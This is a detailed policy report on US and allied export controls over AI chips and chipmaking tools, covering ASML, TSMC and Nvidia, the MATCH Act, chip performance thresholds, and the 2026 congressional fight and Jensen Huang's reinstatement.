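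Chips made on a 7-nanometre process are good enough for serious AI. TSMC used such a process, without EUV, to make Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020 and 2021. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips in much the same way, and it has since moved to a newer process for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and probably have more than 300 running. Without EUV, China can still make AI chips, but at a higher cost, in smaller numbers and some years behind TSMC.

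### The Dutch licences

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and American officials tried to stop the sale. Reuters reported in January 2020 that they first looked for a way to block it themselves. The rule they hoped to use covered a foreign product only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, and the American parts in ASML's machine made up less than that. So they lobbied the Dutch government and gave the prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on what might happen if China got the technology. The Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019, and no EUV machine has gone to China.

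Chinese factories bought DUV machines instead, and the Dutch and US governments then restricted exports of those too, starting with the more advanced models. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. That October, BIS claimed authority over exports of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked one of its export licences. In September 2024, the Netherlands brought the two older models under its own licensing, so ASML applied to the Dutch government for them instead of the US government.

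### Servicing and the Match Act

These rules covered new sales but not the machines China already had, which need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes staff who work full-time on the machines, calibrating them and replacing worn parts. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are.

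Estevez of BIS said in March 2024 that Washington was pressing its allies to stop servicing key components. That December BIS extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties lost patience and introduced the Match Act, which was still before Congress in early December, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). The text of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out this sequence:

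1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments list the machines and factories it covers. Every immersion DUV machine goes on the list. Other machines can qualify unless China or another "country of concern" already makes enough to meet 75% of those countries' demand, at a quality that chipmakers elsewhere would accept.
2. American diplomats have 150 days to persuade allies to match two sets of controls. One stops sales of the listed machines to anywhere in China, apart from existing plants that foreign companies own. The other stops the supply and servicing of equipment at Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and at any facility belonging to Huawei, SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. Officials may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
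3. If an ally has not matched the controls and diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must impose them on that country's exports itself. Its authority would extend to any machine with any American content at all, or with a chip inside that someone presumably designed or made using American technology.
4. The department may lift its controls once the ally has equivalent ones.

The first step, which the bill titles "Identifying chokepoints", is in effect a legal test for a chokepoint. The third would remove the obstacle American officials met in 2019, when ASML's machine had too few American parts. The House version is much the same, though Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching tool.

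Supporters expect most from the servicing ban. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, thinks it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years, and ChinaTalk mentions experts who give the machines less than a year. ChinaTalk itself is more cautious. Most of the engineers who service these machines are Chinese and could do the same job for a new employer. Parts would be harder to find. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Japan's Gigaphoton. The bill doesn't make clear whether those firms could still deliver. A Chinese supplier, RSLaser, might fill the gap, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories already keep older ASML machines running with outside engineers and grey-market parts. Output seems more likely to decline slowly than to stop suddenly.

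### ASML's objections

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the Match Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The same week, Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reported chief executive Christophe Fouquet's view that Chinese lithography firms had made little progress and lacked motivation. The two remarks fit together if the firms lack motivation because Chinese factories can still buy from ASML.

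The Chinese government, however, is already motivated to replace foreign equipment. Since the end of 2025 it has required chipmakers adding factory capacity to source at least half the equipment domestically, a policy that predates the Match Act and would presumably continue if the bill failed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee and a sponsor of the bill, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. Continued sales would not prevent this, though Dassen may be right that a ban would speed it up.

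ASML also has a lot of money at stake. China provided 41% of its system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. The share varies by quarter, and rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third (Taipei Times, 2025). IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which is most of ASML's Chinese business. Service alone brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

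The Dutch government objects on grounds of sovereignty. It says each country should set its own export rules, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China also objects, and it can retaliate. Its embassy in Washington accused the United States of "weaponising" trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and new Chinese decrees threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be unable to comply with both US and Chinese law.

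ChinaTalk cites an awkward precedent from 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan gave way a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the allies would react less strongly to the Match Act, because the pipeline mattered to their energy security, whereas the Act mainly threatens the income of a few companies.

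### What a foundry knows about its customers

ASML's machines are enormous, and its engineers often maintain them for years. TSMC makes chips for around 500 customers and has little reason to see a chip again after shipping it.

Before accepting an order, a foundry establishes who owns the customer, checks the names against government blacklists and asks what the chip is for. The customer then sends a design file, from which the foundry can measure the chip, estimate its transistor count and spot the connections for high-bandwidth memory. These details are enough to recognise a large AI processor, but not to identify its eventual user. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may not see the finished product. TSMC warned investors in April 2025 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final use and users of its chips.

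TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when the foreign direct product rule barred the sales. Four years later the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die (the piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the American government. The design matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese firm affiliated with Bitmain, which sells bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips of 7 nanometres or better, and in January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo.

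By then Huawei had probably received many dies. Lennart Heim, who had moved to RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million to the Sophgo design. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so that would be enough for well over a million processors, minus any that failed. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department had announced a penalty by the end of that year. No public evidence shows that TSMC knew where the dies were going, although an order for millions of large AI dies from such an obscure company might have prompted more questions.

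### The due-diligence rule, and Taiwan's own controls

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that reverses the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any processor from a 16-nanometre process or better is a restricted AI chip, which needs a licence, unless the order meets one of three conditions:

- The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list, or qualifies as an authorised designer, in which case the foundry collects extra information and reports it to BIS.
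- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the limit is well below a leading AI chip. The count covers everything in the finished package, which stops a customer from splitting one processor into several small dies to get under the limit. A transistor count is a sensible test because a packager can check it without relying on the customer's account of what the chip is for, which could be false. The weakness is that the presumption doesn't apply to trusted designers' chips, whatever their size.

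Taiwan has its own controls. In June 2025 its trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to a blacklist, so Taiwanese companies need the government's permission to supply them with strategic goods. The government also keeps TSMC's newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan by requiring the company's factories abroad to run at least a generation behind. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute unrelated to AI, over the status of Taiwan's office there, but suspended them within days.

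### How far China has got on its own

Chinese lithography has advanced quickly from a low base. Most of the figures below come from Tom's Hardware. The 15-watt figure comes from Li (2026), *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

| | China | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | 15 watts (the start-up Langdao Silex); about 100 watts (a team in Harbin) | 600 watts |
| Complete EUV machine | One prototype, which had not exposed a wafer by August 2026 | In commercial use since 2019 |
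| Immersion DUV machines | About 5 in 2026; about 20 planned for 2027 | About 130 a year |

Former ASML engineers built the EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, according to a Reuters investigation published in Daily Sabah as *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). Beijing wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but TechSpot reported that people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

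The South Korean experts in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, are even more sceptical and doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. He also recalls that China announced a DUV machine earlier, and he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

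Aishengna, a state-owned Chinese company, has begun producing immersion DUV machines and expects to deliver the first to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT in 2026, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The chipmakers will use the machines to test their production lines before relying on them for volume production. Many of the components still come from Japan, so further export controls could delay the machines. Even 20 machines in 2027 would be only about 15% of ASML's usual yearly output, but they would give Chinese factories a fallback if ASML's engineers had to leave.

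SMIC's results are harder to establish because neither it nor Huawei publishes yields. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year before, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. That June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Later estimates of Huawei's deliveries are much higher, but they are a poor measure of SMIC's output because Huawei was still using stockpiled TSMC dies, which TechInsights found in samples of the 910C as well.

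Memory may be the tighter limit. BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and the 910C samples contained older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for about 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. Huawei has since announced its own memory for the Ascend 950 series but has not said how much can be produced.

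### The three questions

Developers outside China have no alternative to ASML and very few alternatives to TSMC for large AI chips. Chinese developers can get around part of the restriction, with drawbacks. The quickest way Huawei found around TSMC's refusal was to use another customer's account at TSMC. Replacing ASML's DUV machines will probably take years, and replacing its EUV machines will probably take longer, which is why some proposals for international AI agreements advise governments to keep chipmaking concentrated.

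Governments can give both firms orders, but the quality of the information available from each differs. The United States had to persuade the Dutch government in 2019, whereas it could instruct TSMC by letter in 2024. ASML knows much about where its machines are and how they are running because its engineers work beside them. A servicing ban would presumably end that, so the United States would be giving up, in Farrell and Newman's terms, some of its ability to watch China in order to cut it off. In TSMC's case, nobody was watching closely enough, and the 2025 rule makes foundries and packagers collect the missing information.

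The Match Act's stated purposes are military and commercial. The bill mentions artificial intelligence once, as something "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". Senate Democrats promoted it as a way to preserve the American lead over China in AI and to put American toolmakers on equal terms with ASML, which kept its servicing business in China when they lost theirs.

ASML and TSMC appear never to have refused a customer because of AI safety, and no government appears to have told them to for that reason. In the best-known story of TSMC resisting an AI developer, the objection was financial. The New York Times reported in 2024 that TSMC executives balked when Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted dozens of new factories, because building even a few more was a huge financial risk. Both firms still supply the companies behind every leading American AI developer, and neither is known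 to have made a sale depend on how safely anyone trains a model.

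## Export rules for Nvidia's chips and who decides them

The American rules on Nvidia limit the chips that China can buy, and they have changed far more often than the controls on ASML and TSMC, which limit the chips that China can make. Between October 2022 and January 2026 the US government set technical limits and rewrote them, announced and dropped a licensing system for most of the world, banned one Nvidia chip and then allowed it again, and approved the sale of a much faster one. BIS made the early decisions by issuing detailed regulations. Since 2025 President Trump has made the main ones himself, sometimes within a week of talking to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

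### How the rule measures a chip

Since October 2023 BIS has classified AI chips by two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on (how many binary digits each number takes up). An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones, and both give the same score:

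- 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Chips generally work twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits, and multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels this out. If two number formats give different scores, the higher one counts. Nvidia's datasheets also list doubled speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the calculation, but these don't count under the rule.

The main limit is a score of 4,800. BIS presumably chose it to cover the A100, which scores 4,992. The H100 scores more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370. This is less than half the limit and 15% of the H100's score.

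The second number is performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The H20 has the same area and a density of 2.9. If the rules limited only TPP, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each scored below 4,800, and the customer could wire together as many as it needed. The density limit restricts those chips. A designer can still get under it by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive.

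For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 rule combined the two numbers like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which BIS presumed it would refuse |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | The same |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which could then demand a licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | The same |
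| Anything lower | Anything lower | Nothing under this rule |

### Designing chips to fit

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but slower links, and it later offered them a version of the H100 with slower links too.

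Slower links matter because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which have to keep sharing their results. But engineers can work around some of the delay, and Chinese buyers still got the full computing speed. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it famous, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the condition about links and adding the one about density. Nvidia then designed three more chips for China.

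| Chip | TPP | Density | How it fitted the rule of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | TPP just under 2,400, with density under 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,910 | 3.1 | Density just under 3.2, with TPP under 2,400 |
| L2 | 1,540 | 5.2 | TPP just under 1,600 |

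Each of the last three came within 4% of a limit. This was legal, and predictable for a company facing a published threshold, but it annoyed the Biden administration. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She did not do so with the H20, which stayed legal to sell to China until April 2025.

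TPP also leaves out memory speed, which is where the H20 is strong. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read much of the model from memory for every word or so, and memory speed usually matters more than calculation speed. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the standard H100, so the H20 could be up to a fifth faster at this work, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. In 2023 most people thought of AI chips as chips for training models. By early 2025 developers had "reasoning" models that write thousands of words before they answer, and running models had become a much larger part of what the chips were used for.

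### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last big chip rule mainly affected countries other than China. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before Trump took office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would get almost nothing. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would get a quota.

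BIS let each country in the middle group import a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. That is a lot for a university system but small for an AI company, since OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of that year.

Companies could avoid the quota by meeting BIS's security standards. An approved American cloud company could build in the middle group of countries without using those countries' quotas, as long as it kept at least half its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. Because the government was offering chips in return for security, the Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to the worldwide allocation of compute that Sastry and colleagues described.

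The rule's stated purposes were to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries and to stop China from getting chips through third countries. Anthropic supported it and in April 2025 urged the new administration to keep it with some changes. Nvidia opposed it from the start. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and complained that the previous administration had drafted it in secret. Oracle also attacked it, and Microsoft wanted better treatment for countries such as Poland and Switzerland.

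The rule's opponents won on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, when BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and held back innovation, and that it had insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Nvidia had made both arguments, but so had several other companies and governments, and Trump's officials needed little persuading to drop a Biden rule.

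Trump was touring the Gulf that week, announcing plans for large AI data centres in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The Diffusion Rule would have given the Emirates a published chip allowance, but after its withdrawal the number of chips the country could get depended on negotiation with the White House.

### The H20: banned, allowed and taxed

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 drew attention to the H20. The Republican chair of the House China committee, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the White House to consider restricting the chip. Nvidia wanted to keep selling it. On 9 April NPR reported that the administration had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. But Nvidia later disclosed that officials had told it on the same day that it would need an export licence for the chip.

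BIS did this by letter. It can require one company to get licences for a particular product by informing that company, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two, which filled the gap TPP had left. BIS's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell.

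Huang met Trump in July, and a few days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave two reasons. He said that the United States had conceded H20 sales in talks with China about supplies of rare-earth magnets, and that it made sense to sell Chinese developers Nvidia's fourth-best chip so that they would become "addicted" to American technology.

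Lutnick's second reason resembles Khan and Flynn's 2020 case for keeping China dependent on foreign chips, though they wanted to keep the option of cutting off particular users. Trading chips for magnets is different because it lets China get the restriction lifted by offering something in return. Twenty former officials and security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, who had run the effort against ASML's sales in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse the decision, but he did not.

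In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and AMD give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law under which BIS issues export licences forbids it to charge for them. At the end of August Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation setting out the payment.

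The US government had now changed its stated reason for its H20 policy twice in about four months, first from military risk to a mix of trade concession and commercial strategy, and then to revenue. None of these reasons concerned the safety of AI systems. If the H20 was too dangerous for a Chinese supercomputer in April, a 15% payment in August did not reduce that risk.

### The H200 and the limit of 21,000

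Nvidia next asked to sell China the B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell design with about half the computing power of the full chip, but did not get permission. Trump considered raising the subject with China's leader, Xi Jinping, at their meeting in South Korea in October 2025, but according to the Wall Street Journal his senior advisers, including the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, talked him out of it. Huang's access to the president was not enough to overcome their opposition.

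On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a compromise under which Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and the government would take a 25% cut of the sales. He argued that this would support American jobs and manufacturing, and that Biden's policy had made companies waste billions on weakened products nobody wanted. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, had already been arguing that American sales would take business from Huawei. Democratic senators called the decision a failure of national security, and Moolenaar also objected.

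BIS put the decision into a regulation in January 2026. It kept the TPP limit of 4,800 but stopped presuming that it would refuse every chip above that limit. Officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 easily qualifies for this review, with the same TPP as the H100, 15,800, and memory that runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory that runs at 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000. The government seems to have set the new limits to fit chips it had already decided to allow.

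Under the regulation, the seller must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have bought. The buyer must have procedures to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips first. Because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, this testing brought them into the United States and let the government collect the 25% as an import tariff, which the Constitution's ban on export taxes does not cover.

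### Beijing's side of the decision

Nvidia gained very little from American permission to sell the H20 in China. At the end of July 2025, two weeks after the chip's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its chips contained back doors, citing proposals in Congress for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door or kill switch. Over the next two months, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told some to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip. According to the Financial Times, Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior Chinese leaders. In October, Huang said Nvidia's share of new sales of advanced chips in China had fallen from 95% to zero.

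The H200 did a little better. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers were blocking shipments and that some of Nvidia's suppliers had stopped making parts. Beijing later softened its position for some large companies. Nvidia received licences in May, but the chip drew little interest, and H200 sales in China were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

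The Chinese government may be sincere in refusing Nvidia's chips, because every one that a Chinese company buys is an order that Huawei loses. It may also have been bargaining for better chips while its companies kept using Nvidia's through smuggling and rented data centres abroad. Both are probably true to some extent. Lutnick's plan depended on Chinese companies buying the chips, and their government was free to refuse. The 15% share of H20 sales brought in next to nothing for the same reason.

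### The AI Overwatch Act

Members of Congress who disliked the H200 decision could not undo it, because Congress had given the licensing power to the executive branch. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 to take some of that power back. His committee approved it 42 to 2 the next month.

The bill draws on the law governing weapons sales abroad. Under the version the committee approved, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress the details before licensing the sale of an advanced AI chip to China or another country of concern. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would then have 30 days to review the sale, and Congress could block it by passing a joint resolution.

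This power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. Supporters of the Overwatch Act would therefore mainly gain information and time. This could still matter, since the H20 reversal in July 2025 became public only when Nvidia announced it. A president who had to explain each sale to hostile committees might also approve fewer.

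The White House did not like the bill. In January 2026 several conservative commentators posted similar attacks on it, and Sacks publicly agreed with one who described it as a plot by Trump's opponents to take away his authority. But Mast is a Trump supporter, as were most of the Republicans who voted for the bill.

### The fight over the defence bill

A separate bill on chip exports has little chance if the president opposes it. Supporters have therefore tried to add their measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump wants the extra military spending in the bill and so will have to sign almost anything that comes with it.

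In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, Senator Jim Banks's plan to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which would have been among those buyers, supported it. Nvidia lobbied hard against it. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, and told reporters that the measure would hurt the United States even more than the Diffusion Rule. Negotiators left it out of the final text. On 8 December Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

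The 2026 attempt started from a stronger position. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act on chipmaking machines and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track the location of advanced chips. The vote on the Chip Security Act was 42 to 0. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Senate Republicans also agreed to put the chip measures into the manager's amendment, a large package of changes that party leaders settle in advance and add to the bill all at once.

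The elections delayed the defence bill, and the scandal over Huang broke before Congress returned to it. In early November he confirmed a relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. By 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for limiting China's access, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), and lawmakers were pushing a fourth bill, on Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad.

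The scandal did not cause all of this, since the three committee votes came months earlier and the White House was already negotiating. Its officials gave congressional staff their comments on the export measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. The scandal does seem to have made it harder for the White House to side openly with Nvidia. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that supports the bills, said so in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), adding that White House support was the remaining hurdle.

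On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support carries extra weight because his committee handles export controls in the Senate. Which of the measures, if any, would be in the final defence bill was still undecided that day. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another campaign group, the Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. Steinhauser is a lobbyist guessing about a bill he wants to pass, and nobody has produced evidence of such a deal.

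If the measures fail in December, they will probably come back soon. Democrats, who won the midterm elections and take control of Congress in January, were already demanding tighter controls, according to MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls*. The new Congress would have to start the bills over, and Trump could still veto them.

### Nvidia and the groups against it

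A former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for several months told the Straits Times that the company was the biggest opponent of both the Chip Security and AI Overwatch acts. The source is anonymous, but the description fits Nvidia's public conduct. Until the Justice Department brought smuggling charges in 2025, Huang and Nvidia denied that chips were being smuggled, which supported the company's argument that it didn't need to track them.

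Much of the other lobbying goes through trade associations. In September 2026 industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the measures. They argued that even the appearance of more government control over American technology would make foreign customers stop trusting it, and that the Match Act would damage relations with allies. Roll Call, citing Axios, noted that Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition.

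The best argument on Nvidia's side is that export restrictions would help Huawei. Castro (2026) argued in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help Chinese ones, and that the government should target particular offenders instead. He works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. This argument is reasonable, and ASML makes a similar one about its machines. But it depends on Chinese companies being willing and able to buy American chips, and weak sales of the H200 suggest that Beijing may push them towards Huawei whatever Congress does.

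Huang's position is closer to his opponents' than the lobbying suggests. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, sets out three principles: the world should build its AI on American technology, the United States should get the best chips first and the most of them, and developers should be free to publish open models. The second is roughly what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Nvidia accepts that aim but doesn't want a law that decides whom it serves first.

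On the other side, groups with links to AI safety have been more visible in this fight than in the earlier ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on catastrophic risks and more immediate harms from AI. Steinhauser was a Republican strategist before he started the Alliance for Secure AI, so between them they can talk to both parties. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports export controls and that Carson helps lead. Anthropic says its concern is safety and national security, but it also competes with Chinese developers that want the same chips.

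In the press coverage of the defence bill, both groups talked about China and the politics of the vote. Neither MacKenzie nor Steinhauser claimed that the chip bills would prevent an AI catastrophe. This may be good tactics, since a senator who has never thought about rogue AI can still vote against arming China. But it means a victory would not show that Congress accepts their reasons.

### Who controls Nvidia?

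Huang resigned in November 2026 and was back as chief executive less than two weeks later. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the board rejected his first offer to return. On Sunday 22 November, Trump posted that bringing Huang back would be best for the company and the country. The next morning, the board announced that it had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

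In its announcement, Nvidia gave two reasons for reinstating Huang. The directors had met him several times and were satisfied that he was being candid with them, and "input from senior levels of the United States government" had left them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) relays the New York Times's more detailed account of this input: Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to work with the board, and Vance sought two assurances that it needed, that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that he was not facing criminal charges.

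Trump took credit for the decision, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" and that he had been "represented at the board". His public reason was that Huang was the right man for the job. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reported that officials also mentioned economic concerns. Nvidia's share price jumped on the news.

An American president has no legal power to choose the head of a private company. But only the government could tell the directors whether it regarded a person as a security risk or planned to charge him. The government also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. There is no public evidence that Trump threatened the board or offered it anything on licences, and the directors may have wanted Huang back anyway once the risk was gone. Still, they had rejected him days before, and the main known change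 since then was that the White House stepped in.

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December 2026, a year to the day after his friendly visit to its Republicans. He disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)). Trump intervened again during the hearing, posting that the government's investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to carry on if it found nothing important (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)).

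The senators mainly accused Nvidia of putting its profits ahead of national security. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors about his sales to China. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told Huang that he believed nothing Huang said and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Huang accepted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He also denied giving the businesswoman confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy.

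A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but the department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission is looking into whether Nvidia misled its investors. Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer had given separate interviews to House members earlier that week, and a committee summary found that they appeared to contradict each other on several points, according to Wang (2026), in *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*.

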